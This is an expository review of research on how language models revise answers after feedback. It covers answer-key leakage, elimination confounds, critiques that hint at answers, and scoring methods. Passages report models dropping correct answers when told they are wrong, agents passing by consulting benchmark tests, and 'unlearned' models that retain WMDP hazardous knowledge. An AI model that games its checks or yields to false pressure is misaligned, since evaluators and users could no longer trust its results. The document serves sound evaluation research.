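In *Lost in the Logic*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Malik (2024) kept the correct answer out of the reflections. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attempted 43 five-option logic games like those in the LSAT's analytical reasoning section. After an error, the model was told only that its answer was incorrect, wrote a diagnosis of its mistake, and tried once more. Malik left the failed solution out of the final prompt because models that could see it tended to repeat the same answer.

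GPT-3.5 corrected 11 of 34 errors (32%), and GPT-4 corrected 11 of 24 (46%). Eliminating the wrong answer and guessing randomly among the rest would correct 25% on average. A guesser would do at least as well as GPT-3.5 about one time in five, and at least as well as GPT-4 about one time in fifty.

Malik also read the diagnoses and compared them with the actual errors. Whenever GPT-4 correctly identified its mistake, its revised answer was right. This is better evidence of new reasoning than the recovery rate alone, because a model can switch to its second choice without finding the faulty step. GPT-3.5 tended to write the same vague plan each time but sometimes still reached the right answer.

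The contrast with GPT-4's 18% on similar questions in Renze and Guven's test suggests that writing a diagnosis may help more than being told only that the answer was wrong. But the two studies used different versions of GPT-4, and Malik chose a type of logic game on which the model was already fairly strong. Sampling also varied the answers more in the thesis, so some corrections may have come from simply generating another answer. With only 24 errors to correct, the comparison is weak evidence.

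### Barring the first answer

When a model repeats a rejected option, the retry doesn't reveal its knowledge of the others. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, prevented this by removing the model's first answer from the options. They were studying machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, and wanted to measure whether knowledge that seemed to be gone would reappear on a second attempt.

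The researchers tested versions of two open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, on four-option questions from WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. The model answered with a single letter. If the answer was wrong, the model was told so and chose again. In one condition it could repeat the rejected letter, and in the other the program selected the highest-scoring of the remaining three. The table gives Llama's results on the biology questions with the rejected letter excluded.

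| Version of Llama-3-8B | First answer | Second answer, first one barred | Blind exclusion predicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 83.1% | 78.0% | 5.2 points |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 75.7% | 50.0% | 25.7 points |
| Negative preference optimization | 24.9% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 20.2 points |
| Representation misdirection | 26.9% | 53.8% | 51.2% | 2.6 points |

Of the three methods, gradient ascent trains the model to give lower probability to the text it should forget, negative preference optimization treats that text as a bad example, and representation misdirection disrupts the model's internal activity on the targeted topics. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper. Pan and Wang do compare their results with chance, which they put at 50% for accuracy after both rounds and 33% for the second choice alone.

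Their 50% figure is right for a model that starts near 25%, as most of the unlearned models did. It should be 78% for the original Llama, which already answered two-thirds of the questions correctly.

After gradient ascent, Llama's first answers were no better than guessing, but its accuracy more than tripled after one retry. Ruling out the rejected answer and guessing among the other three options would account for about half of the 50.7-point gain. The model evidently still had some of the knowledge, because it picked the right option from those three 67.5% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

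For representation misdirection, accuracy doubled from 26.9% to 53.8%, but blind guessing among the three remaining letters would have produced nearly all of this gain. Without that baseline, the increase could easily be mistaken for a substantial return of the removed knowledge.

When the gradient-ascent version was allowed to repeat its first answer, it reached 59.2%, compared with 75.7% when repeats were barred. It changed only 58% of its wrong answers, but the published figures imply that about 79% of the changed answers were right. Barring repeats therefore forced the model to use its knowledge on more questions, but was not the only source of the effect.

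New reasoning is an unlikely explanation, since the model produced only a letter and had no room to work through the question. The model may already have ranked the correct option second in the first round. Pan and Wang could have tested this by checking the second-highest option in that round, before the model read that its answer was wrong.

Results from the second set of questions, on cybersecurity, suggest how knowledge could be hidden in this way. Five unlearned versions of Zephyr had exactly the same first-round accuracy, 26.57%, as they would if they all answered every question with the same letter. If the Llama versions did something similar, their first answers would reveal almost nothing about their knowledge, and barring those answers would uncover a largely intact ranking of the other options. The gradient-ascent version of Llama scored 67.5% among three options, close to the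 original Llama's 66.9% among four.

For a test of unlearning, it matters little whether the knowledge was in the first ranking or appeared after the feedback, because either way the training failed to remove it. But the same result would be poor evidence that a model reasons better on a second attempt.

### When a checker really exists

Stopping once an attempt succeeds is fair in programming, where unit tests check that each part of a program gives the expected output. Huang and colleagues recognise this as an exception to their criticism. If a model will have the same tests when people use it, an evaluation without them would underestimate what it can do.

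Ruling out wrong answers usually helps little when the answer is a program, because eliminating one failed program barely narrows the search. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. It solved 60% on a single attempt, and the same share when it could run tests and revise its code without first writing a reflection. With both tests and reflections, it solved 68%.

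If an agent revises its code until it passes the tests that determine its score, those tests are an answer key. Shinn and colleagues avoided this by having the agent write its own tests and submit one final program for grading. They argue that results obtained by consulting the benchmark's tests should not be reported as single-attempt accuracy.

The agent's own tests were less reliable. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed them were wrong, and the agent raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. An evaluation with a perfect checker would have missed this problem, because the agent would never have stopped at a wrong program.

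Process of elimination can be a legitimate part of a model's performance when there are few possible solutions. Suppose a program runs only if a setting has the right value, and there are four possible values. A model that tries each in turn will find the right one in at most four attempts. The user will then have a working program, and it makes no difference to them whether the model understood the setting.

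This holds only if the user has the same checker and can tolerate the failed attempts. Trying four settings on a test machine takes a few minutes, but trying four drugs on a patient may do serious harm before the right one is found. The checker must also detect the failures that matter, because a model that keeps trying options will eventually find one that passes a weak test. Even then, the score measures the model and checker together. If a program that tries the settings in random order does equally well, the result is no evidence of better reasoning.

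Some tasks test elimination directly. Kim and colleagues had an agent operate simple web pages, including one where it had to guess a number from 0 to 9 using the page's feedback. The agent planned to enter the digits in order, which is certain to work if carried out. But each guess took several clicks and keystrokes, more than 50 steps for all ten digits, and the agent sometimes strayed from its plan. It found the number in only 20% of trials.

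## Detailed critiques, and models that repeat rejected answers

The verdict "wrong" rules out one option, but a written critique can rule out more because a critic who knows the right answer can hint at it. In the planet example, the model chose Saturn from a list of Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Saturn, and the right answer was Jupiter. A critic could locate the error ("You compared the two giant planets incorrectly"), narrow the options ("Small rocky planets turn slowly") or give the answer indirectly ("Think about the largest planet").

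Each of these comments leaves Jupiter as the only option, although none contains the word "Jupiter" or the letter B. Even the first reveals the answer, though it seems to concern only the reasoning, because the list has just one other giant planet. After any of these comments, a model could answer correctly every time without working out how fast Jupiter rotates.

In practice, models often fail to use even the verdict that an answer is wrong. Some repeat the answer after reading that verdict several times, so ruling out rejected answers can explain less of the gain from critiques than is arithmetically possible.

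### Hints that survive masking

Researchers usually tell the critic not to reveal the answer, and some also have a program search for it. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) describes a program that checks each hint for the exact text of the final answer. The highest leakage rate was about 8% for the smaller of two Llama models and about 2% for the larger. The true rates could be higher, because the program cannot detect a hint that points to the answer without stating it.

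In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write feedback for high school students on seven multiple-choice biology questions, told it not to give the answer, and read the messages for such hints. Of the 222 messages, 29 (13%) still pointed to the answer indirectly, and the researchers left responses to those messages out of their analysis. Two of the six feedback styles produced 18 of the 29. One gave concrete steps for revising the answer, and the other covered every logical element needed to reach the correct one. Such detailed explanations often narrowed the possible answers.

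Masking can even create a clue. Suppose a critic explains why options A, C and D fail and why B fits, and a program replaces each "B" with a placeholder. The critique now shows three rejected letters and one hidden letter, so the model can work out the answer from the masking alone.

A better audit tests whether the hint makes the answer easier to guess. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a system that writes hints for questions about images. Its audit trained a text classifier to pick the right answer from the four options, with or without the hint. The hint never significantly improved the classifier's accuracy over the 25% expected from guessing. This is stronger evidence than a word search, but the classifier sees neither the question nor an earlier answer. Given the comment about the two giant planets, it could only narrow the options to Jupiter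 and Saturn, whereas a model that had just tried Saturn could infer that the answer is Jupiter.

Low leakage rates can also add up over many rounds. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, had "teacher" models comment on the failed attempts of "student" models. On two benchmarks, another model judged that no more than 5% of the teachers' messages leaked information that trivially helped the student. But a student with ten attempts can receive nine messages. If each message had an independent 5% chance of leaking, 37% of the students that used all ten attempts would receive at least one leak.

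Cupiał and colleagues also measured how much it helps when the teacher knows the answer. On Linguini, a set of puzzles about unfamiliar languages, giving the teacher the answer raised the students' accuracy after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. The effect was much smaller on olympiad maths. A teacher who knows the answer can diagnose errors more reliably and give better hints about the answer, and these results do not show how much each contributed.

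### Ten attempts at the same question

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models gain from critiques under nearly ideal conditions. They gave three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to ten attempts at each question. The nine tasks were two sets of competition maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two trivia sets (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA), and multiplication of five-digit numbers in decimal and in hexadecimal.

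After each error, the model received all its earlier answers and feedback at one of three levels. Binary feedback stated only that the answer was incorrect. At the second level, the model critiqued its own answer, and at the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique. Both critics had the correct answer, and for AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA they also had a full worked solution available. They were instructed not to reveal the answer, and a program masked the correct letter on multiple-choice questions and the final answer on others. The loop stopped at the first correct answer, so accuracy could not fall with more attempts.

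Jiang and colleagues considered whether models would get through MMLU and MMLU-Pro by elimination, answering A, then B, then C. They instead found choice persistence, in which models often stayed with one or two options for several rounds even though the feedback had marked them wrong. They don't give a rate for this pattern, but their GPQA results imply that it was strong.

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and the models chose from four options, A to D, according to the paper's appendix. A model that never repeated a rejected answer would therefore have reached 100% by the fourth of its ten attempts. Llama-4-Maverick reached 96.5% with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques. This was 10.6 points higher than its score with binary feedback, which was therefore 85.9%.

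These percentages are consistent with a test on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest subset. If so, the model left 28 questions unsolved with binary feedback and 7 with critiques. On each of the 28, it gave ten answers without choosing the right option. Only three options were wrong, so at least seven of the ten answers repeated an option that had already failed, unless the program could not read some of the answers.

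The same reasoning applies to MMLU-Pro, where ten attempts are just enough to try all ten options. A model that never repeated an answer would have reached 100%, but both versions of Claude left some questions unsolved.

Some of the 10.6 points that critiques added on GPQA could still come from exclusion. Binary feedback already gave Maverick all the information it needed to rule out failed options, but the critiques may have made it act on that information. A model might drop option B after reading a paragraph on why B fails, even if the word "incorrect" was not enough. If the model then moves to its original second choice, the critique has produced ranked elimination. Some of the other corrections may have come from hints, and some from better reasoning.

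Results on AIME show that critiques can help even when ruling out answers barely does. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so eliminating a few makes almost no difference. Maverick still reached 73.3% with critiques, 26.7 points above its score with binary feedback. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is 8 problems. The critic also had the full solution and could pass on much of the method with the final number masked. The gain is better evidence that a model can follow guidance than that it can find its own mistakes.

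Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that the Claude models never solved, and human annotators agreed with a sample of its labels 96% of the time. On the four tasks they report, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to the Claude models not following clear and accurate feedback. Bad questions are not the main explanation, because at least one of the three Llama models failed on 29 GPQA questions, but all three failed on only two of these.

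One of their examples shows this persistence and why it is hard to judge. Llama-4-Scout answered wheat to an MMLU question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. In the critique, it was told not to focus on "one widely known crop" and to look for the cereal whose yields improved first. This nearly rules out wheat, yet the model answered wheat again and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. Many histories also credit Borlaug's wheat, so there was some reason to repeat the answer. The critique gave little help in choosing another option, since the list also included barley and millet, which are cereals.

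### Letting a program discard failed answers

To counter the repetition, Jiang and colleagues first made the sampling more random with each attempt. This varied the answers but barely improved accuracy. They then had the model generate 25 answers on each attempt. A program discarded those that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. If none were left, it picked one of the 25 anyway. This improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and other tasks, although the models still fell short of the accuracy they could have reached by following all the feedback.

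Jiang and colleagues conclude that forcing models to explore new solution paths helps. On closed-answer tasks, part of the explanation is simpler, because the program rules out rejected answers that the model failed to rule out itself.

Suppose that on a four-option question, a model gives a rejected option a probability of 90% and the right one 5%, with the last 5% spread over the other two. A single new answer is right 5% of the time. If the program instead samples 25 answers, at least one differs from the rejected option 93% of the time. Picking at random from the answers that differ is right half the time, so overall accuracy on that attempt is 46%. This is a ninefold increase, although the model's probabilities have not changed. Once three different options have failed, the remaining one must be correct.

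The filter can also help on open-ended questions. The calculation is the same if the right number makes up half of the samples left after the program discards a common wrong answer. However, a model can produce a new wrong number on every attempt, while a four-option question has only three wrong answers.

The experiment therefore shows that repetition was holding the models back, but not that they reasoned better once the program prevented it.

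### Why rejected answers come back

Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link between persistence and a model's initial confidence, how familiar the subject was, or how many steps the problem needed. Their settings probably contributed to the persistence. Every model except Claude with extended thinking always gave its single most likely answer, so its answer could change only if the feedback made a different answer the most likely.

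The text of the failed answer may also make the model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports experiments on small models that issue commands to software tools. After seeing a command fail, the models reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript. On one set of tasks, the error message slightly increased the chance of repetition, plausibly because it named the tool and the faulty input again. The prompt in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also contained every failed answer.

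Results from a method that removes the faulty text further support this explanation. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary critiques with a procedure that rewrites the faulty sentence in the model's answer, deletes what depends on it, and lets the model continue from there. The test used GPQA questions without the answer options, so the model could not improve by eliminating options. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 46.0% after nine rounds of ordinary critiques and to 69.1% with the rewriting.

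The rewriting replaces a mistake with a correction rather than only deleting it. Choi and colleagues therefore tried weaker feedback on logic puzzles, telling the models only that the resident of House 1 was not Alice, instead of that the resident was Eric and not Alice. The models still made better use of this feedback, which only ruled out an answer, when the error was removed from the conversation than when it was left in.

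Reinforcement learning on single answers is another possible cause, because it rewards a model for being right the first time and tends to concentrate its probability on one answer. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way and gave it five attempts at maths problems. When it failed all five, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases.

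A model could repeat itself this much by ignoring the feedback, without actively resisting it. If it gives a particular answer with a probability of 91.5% regardless of "try again", it will repeat that answer on all of the next four attempts 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues reduced the repetition by training the model over several attempts and penalizing repeated answers. Its success rate over several attempts was up to 14% higher than after single-answer training. But on a multiple-choice test, penalizing repetition would also teach a model to work through the list of options.

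Recent models differ widely in how often they repeat a failed answer. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions on two programming benchmarks were identical to the failed attempt. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same program. Editing code differs from choosing a lettered answer, but these results suggest that current models may not all behave like those in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

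### Giving up right answers

A model that readily changes its answer will do well when only its wrong answers are sent back for another attempt. Researchers can test whether the model evaluates the feedback or merely complies by using sham feedback, which tells it that its answer is wrong regardless of whether it is.

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, did this with Resonance-8B, a small model trained to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The task is open-ended because the model must write out a molecule's structure. After the model's first answer to each of 5,000 questions, they sent it a second message and compared the effects of several wordings. The ranges in the table cover three successive stages of the model's training.

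| What followed the first answer | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review the answer | 3.2–5.7% | 1.1–1.8% |
| Statement that the answer was incorrect | 21.5–32.3% | 6.0–6.4% |
| New attempt with no earlier answer in view | 25.1–41.8% | 17.2–17.7% |

When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its incorrect ones. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the neutral review at the first stage of training and 9.2 points lower at the last. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the model responds to being told it is wrong as if it had been ordered to switch, without weighing whether the verdict is likely to be true.

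They add that an ideal model would ignore the message, since it contains no information about the reaction. That is too strict, because the model has no way to detect that the message is a sham, and a verdict from a reliable examiner is good evidence even without a reason. The results do show that when the model gave up an answer, it seldom found a better one. A new attempt corrected almost three times as many errors as a retry after the message that the answer was wrong. This fits the idea that the model does worse when it can see its failed answer.

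The same behaviour would look like successful self-correction if the program used an answer key to send back only wrong answers. At the last stage of training, 41.6% of the model's first answers were right. The 6.4% recovery rate would have raised accuracy by 3.7 points if the program had sent back only the wrong ones. Because the program sent back every answer, the model also lost 13.4 points on questions it had got right and finished 9.7 points below its starting accuracy. These figures come from a single 8-billion-parameter model on a single task, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

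Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, developed measures of compliance for multiple-choice questions. They placed a ready-made answer in the conversation as if the model had given it, followed by a user's argument for a different option, and then recorded the model's next choice. They used every possible pair of options, in both orders. Their main indices are all proportions between 0 and 1:

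| Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Stickiness | How often the model keeps the answer attributed to it |
| Accepts Wrong Rebuttal | How often it adopts the user's option when that option is wrong |
| Defer-to-Truth | How often it adopts the user's option when that option is right |
| Abandon Truth | How often it leaves the attributed answer when that answer was right |
| Selective Deference | Defer-to-Truth minus Accepts Wrong Rebuttal, rescaled so that 0.5 means the model does not discriminate |
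| Sycophancy | How consistently it sides with the user when the two options trade places |
| Stubbornness | How consistently it keeps the attributed answer when they trade places |

A model may adopt the user's option simply because it is right, so it matters that the user argues for each option in turn. If the model prefers whichever option the user is arguing for both times, the user's position is deciding the answer.

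Dunlap and colleagues tested 17 combinations of OpenAI models and reasoning settings on two physics questions. The second, about the path of a ball when its string breaks, had five options. GPT-4.1 mini never answered it correctly on its own, but was right 20% of the time after a rebuttal, only because it always adopted the user's option, which was correct in a fifth of the conversations. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted every correct rebuttal and only 13% of the wrong ones. At its lowest setting, it usually kept whatever answer the conversation attributed to it.

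A critic with the answer key argues only for right answers, so an evaluation that relies on one measures little besides Defer-to-Truth. GPT-4.1 nano scored a perfect 1 on this index for the first question, about a basketball rolling down a ramp, but it also accepted 98% of the wrong rebuttals. Its Selective Deference was barely above 0.5. Two questions are too few to rank models, and Dunlap and colleagues did not calculate statistical significance, but the example shows why a model's often correcting its answers after accurate critiques is weak evidence of good judgement.

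### How much of a critique's benefit is elimination

Critiques can raise accuracy substantially on tasks where there are no options to eliminate. Yen and colleagues studied tasks in which an answer has to meet a list of criteria, such as declining a request for a specified reason. They measured the share of criteria missed on the first attempt that a model met in its best later attempt. Models met 36.5% of these criteria when they retried independently, 34.4% when given only a verdict, and 36.8% when given critiques from a model that had not seen the criteria. They met 73.8% when the critic had seen the criteria.

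On these tasks, then, a critique helped no more than another attempt unless the critic knew what the grader was looking for. The added benefit came from that privileged information rather than from ruling out options. In ordinary use, a person who knows what they want provides such information, and a model can use it to improve an answer, but this is different from a model discovering its own mistake.

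Some of the improvement comes from retrying rather than from the critique. Cupiał and colleagues let models retry up to ten times without comments, stopping when an answer was right. On four open-ended benchmarks of maths, programming and puzzles, this alone produced between 43% and 56% of the gain that models achieved with their best teacher. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of teachers, because the researchers picked the most successful one for each student after seeing the results. A model's comments on its own work added little to plain retries on most of the benchmarks.

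Because models repeat rejected answers, the random-elimination baseline is a poor estimate of how much they gain by ruling out options on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, subtracting that baseline would leave Maverick's critiques with a negative effect after ten attempts, even though they led to correct answers on about 21 questions that were not solved with binary feedback. The binary-feedback result is a better starting point, but it underestimates the gain from ruling out options if critiques lead a model to drop answers it would otherwise have repeated.

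The problem may grow as models improve in other ways. Elimination explains so little of these results largely because the models kept repeating rejected answers. A newer model that stops doing this will approach 100% on a four-option test within four attempts, whether or not it understands the critiques.

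## Self-refinement without an answer key

When a model reviews its own answer without the answer key, no option drops out. In the planet example, a model that picked Saturn and is then asked to look again still has four planets to choose from, and nothing has made Saturn less likely.

Changing answers blindly is costly under these conditions. Suppose a model changes a share s of its answers regardless of whether they are right, and picks at random among the other M − 1 options. It loses a share s of its right answers and fixes s/(M − 1) of its wrong ones. If its first accuracy is x, the change in accuracy is

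s × [(1 − x)/(M − 1) − x].

Switching answers at random lowers accuracy whenever the first accuracy, x, is above 1/M, the accuracy of guessing among M options. With five options and a first accuracy of 60%, switching half the answers at random lowers accuracy by 25 points. The same switching would add 5 points if a program used the answer key to send back only wrong answers. Switching to the model's second choice lowers accuracy less than switching at random, but still lowers it if the model's beliefs are calibrated, because the second choice is right less often than the first.

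Exclusion therefore can't explain a gain from intrinsic self-correction, but the confound can return in two ways. A prompt can suggest that the answer is wrong, and the model then behaves as if an option had been eliminated. An evaluator can also count a question as solved if the answer was right in any round, which uses the answer key after the fact.

### Answers fixed and answers broken

Revision turns some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. The net change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. The table shows four hypothetical models that each get 60 of 100 questions right before revision.

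| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Final score | Score if the key sends back only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Changes a few at random | 4 | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Changes many at random | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Finds some real mistakes | 2 | 10 | 68 | 70 |

Only the last model improved by reviewing its work. With the answer key, however, it scores 10 points lower than the model that changes many answers at random.

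A model that simply answers again will, on average, go from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. If it gets a question right with probability p on each independent attempt, each of these changes has probability p(1 − p). A large number of corrections is therefore weak evidence of useful review unless clearly fewer answers go from right to wrong.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, express the final accuracy as

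x × (share of right answers kept) + (1 − x) × (share of wrong answers fixed).

A model that is 60% accurate on its first attempt therefore improves only if the share of its wrong answers that it fixes is more than 1.5 times the share of its right answers that it breaks. At 90% accuracy, the first share must be more than nine times the second.

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers questions to check its first answer. On AQuA, Claude corrected 36% of its wrong answers and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones, which they describe as effective correction with little misjudgement. But Claude's initial accuracy was 81.3%, so at these rates it would gain 6.7 percentage points and lose 6.5, a net gain of only about 0.2 points.

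### Prompts that suggest a mistake

In 2023, Huang and colleagues removed the answer key from their experiments and gave the models two rounds of self-correction on every question. They used the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
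| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

After one round of self-refinement on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 answered about 460 fewer of the 1,221 questions correctly, so it must have abandoned at least half of its initially correct answers. With the answer key, the same prompt had raised its accuracy to 89.7%. GPT-4 answered only 5 fewer of its 200 questions correctly, which could be chance.

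Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, and that the prompt pushes the model toward one of them. GSM8K questions have no answer options, and GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. The prompt could still turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. When prompted to find problems, it marked the calculation as wrong and changed the answer to $37.50.

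The effect depends on the model as well as the wording. Huang and colleagues chose the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because the March version almost always marked its first answer as correct. They also tried other feedback prompts on GSM8K, and none raised accuracy.

Yang and colleagues varied the wording more systematically. They gave Llama-3-8B yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark, 62.3% of which it answered correctly at first, and followed each answer with one of three prompts. The table's last column, calculated from their figures, shows what the accuracy would have been after one retry if a program had sent back only the wrong answers.

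| Second prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy without the key | Accuracy with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the answer is probably correct | 96.1% | 8.9% | 63.2% | 65.7% |
| Repeats the question | 86.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and requests another answer | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 85.8% |

The "Are you sure?" prompt gives the worst result without the answer key and by far the best with it. An evaluator who compared prompts in a loop guided by the key would therefore choose the one that harms results the most in ordinary use, where there is no key.

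Even a neutral request can make a model switch answers too often. When Yang and colleagues repeated the question, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 85.0% to 77.4%. It fixed 52.9% of its errors, more than twice the 25% expected from one random guess among the untried options, but it also abandoned 18.3% of its right answers. If an answer key had been used to limit retries to wrong answers, the corrections would have looked like strong evidence of better reasoning.

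### Counting a question as solved if any round was right

Suppose a model revises its answer five times without feedback, and the evaluator counts the question as solved if any of the six answers is right. The score is the same as if a program had used the answer key to stop the model at its first right answer, because later revisions can't change the score. On a four-option question, a model that answers A, B, C and D in turn always gets full marks.

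The difference between this score and final accuracy can be very large. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula from Yang and colleagues to many rounds by treating the two rates as constant. Accuracy then approaches the level at which the flows cancel out:

(share of wrong answers fixed) / (share of wrong answers fixed + share of right answers broken).

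This limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. For GPT-4 Turbo's rates on CommonSenseQA, it is 0.529/(0.529 + 0.183), or 74.3%, and the model would almost reach it within five rounds. Over those rounds, the share of questions answered correctly at least once would rise from 85.0% to 99.7%. The 99.7% is probably too high, since errors that survive several rounds tend to be harder to fix. Still, the same answers could support a claim that self-refinement solves nearly everything or that it lowers accuracy by 11 points.

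Any-round scoring is legitimate if someone can recognise the right answer among several candidates. It then measures whether the model can produce the answer at all, as pass@k does for independent samples.

### The same questions with and without options

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answer format changes how self-correction works. Six models received the same questions as multiple choice and as free generation, where the model writes its own answer. The questions came from two benchmarks: DisambiguationQA, which tests whether a model can tell whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and TinyTruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The published accuracies imply 120 questions in the first and 95 in the second.

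The models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each answered once and then revised its answer up to five times. The prompt asked each model to review its previous responses, without suggesting that they were wrong. The table averages the published accuracies over the six models and three prompting styles.

| Benchmark and format | First answer | After one revision | After five revisions |
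|---|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA, multiple choice | 36.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| DisambiguationQA, free generation | 21.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| TinyTruthfulQA, multiple choice | 57.0% | 59.5% | 61.1% |
| TinyTruthfulQA, free generation | 73.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

Multiple-choice scores rose 4 points on TinyTruthfulQA, where free generation lost almost 2, but barely changed on DisambiguationQA. If having a list to eliminate from were enough to make self-correction work, multiple choice should have gained more on both benchmarks. Absolute scores are hard to compare across formats because a program matched the chosen letters to the key, while language models graded the written answers. The changes within each format are more informative, though small.

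Rahmani and colleagues plot how often models changed wrong answers to right ones (correct flips) and right answers to wrong ones (incorrect flips), but they don't print the numbers. They report few flips of either kind in multiple choice, where models mostly kept right answers but also seldom fixed wrong ones. Free generation produced more of both, with correct flips early on and a growing share of incorrect ones in later rounds. The researchers conclude that writing out answers lets a model recover from mistakes but also drift away from the question, while choosing from a fixed list makes answers stable and errors hard to undo.

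Their tables support this only in part. Average accuracy in free generation on TinyTruthfulQA fell at the first revision, which doesn't fit the paper's account of rapid early gains. Multiple-choice results weren't always stable either. With the plain prompt on DisambiguationQA, Llama-3.1-8B went from 42 right answers to 50, back to 42, then to 47 and 53 over the last four revisions, so its answers must have switched between right and wrong at least 27 times. The text also reports accuracy below 20% for the two strongest models in free generation on this benchmark, but the table shows between 33% and 41%.

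In one of their examples, a question asks which church all Mexicans belong to, and the right option is A, that there is no such church. Llama-3.1-8B first chose B, switched to D for four rounds, and chose A only in the fifth revision. Final-answer scoring and any-round scoring both count this as solved, but if the model had switched away from A in a sixth revision, only any-round scoring would.

The paper labels its main charts "cumulative accuracy" but never defines the term. It most likely means the accuracy of the current answer at each round. The paper's stated aim is to maximise the accuracy of the last answer, and its text describes the curves in the main chart as levelling off or declining, which a count of questions solved in any round could never do. The results in the table above therefore don't contain the form of exclusion in which a question counts once any round gets it right.

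### Models trained to correct themselves or to reason

Training can teach a model to assume that its earlier answer was wrong. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes a model trained to revise its answers using examples in which every earlier attempt was incorrect. Because the training included no examples of leaving a correct answer unchanged, the model changed about 38% of correct answers back to incorrect ones when it was used. The researchers addressed this by using a vote or a separate verifier to choose among all the revisions, instead of always taking the last one.

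In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on BoolQ examples in which the first answer was always wrong and the second right. The model learned to switch its answers. It fixed 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones, so accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. If the researchers had used the answer key to send back only the wrong answers, the model would have scored 99.5%.

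When training also included examples where the first answer was right and should stay, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.0% without an answer key, compared with a rise from 63.6% to 63.8% after ordinary training. Exclusion can't explain this gain, but some of it may not come from correcting wrong answers. On tasks with fixed options, Yang and colleagues estimate accuracy from the average probability that a model gives to the right option. A second pass that only makes the model more decisive can raise this average without changing which option is most probable.

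Some models can fix errors but don't do so unprompted. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own answer, mostly in maths problems without answer options. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed 89.3% of this gap. But every answer in this test contained a mistake, so the figures measure only changes from wrong to right.

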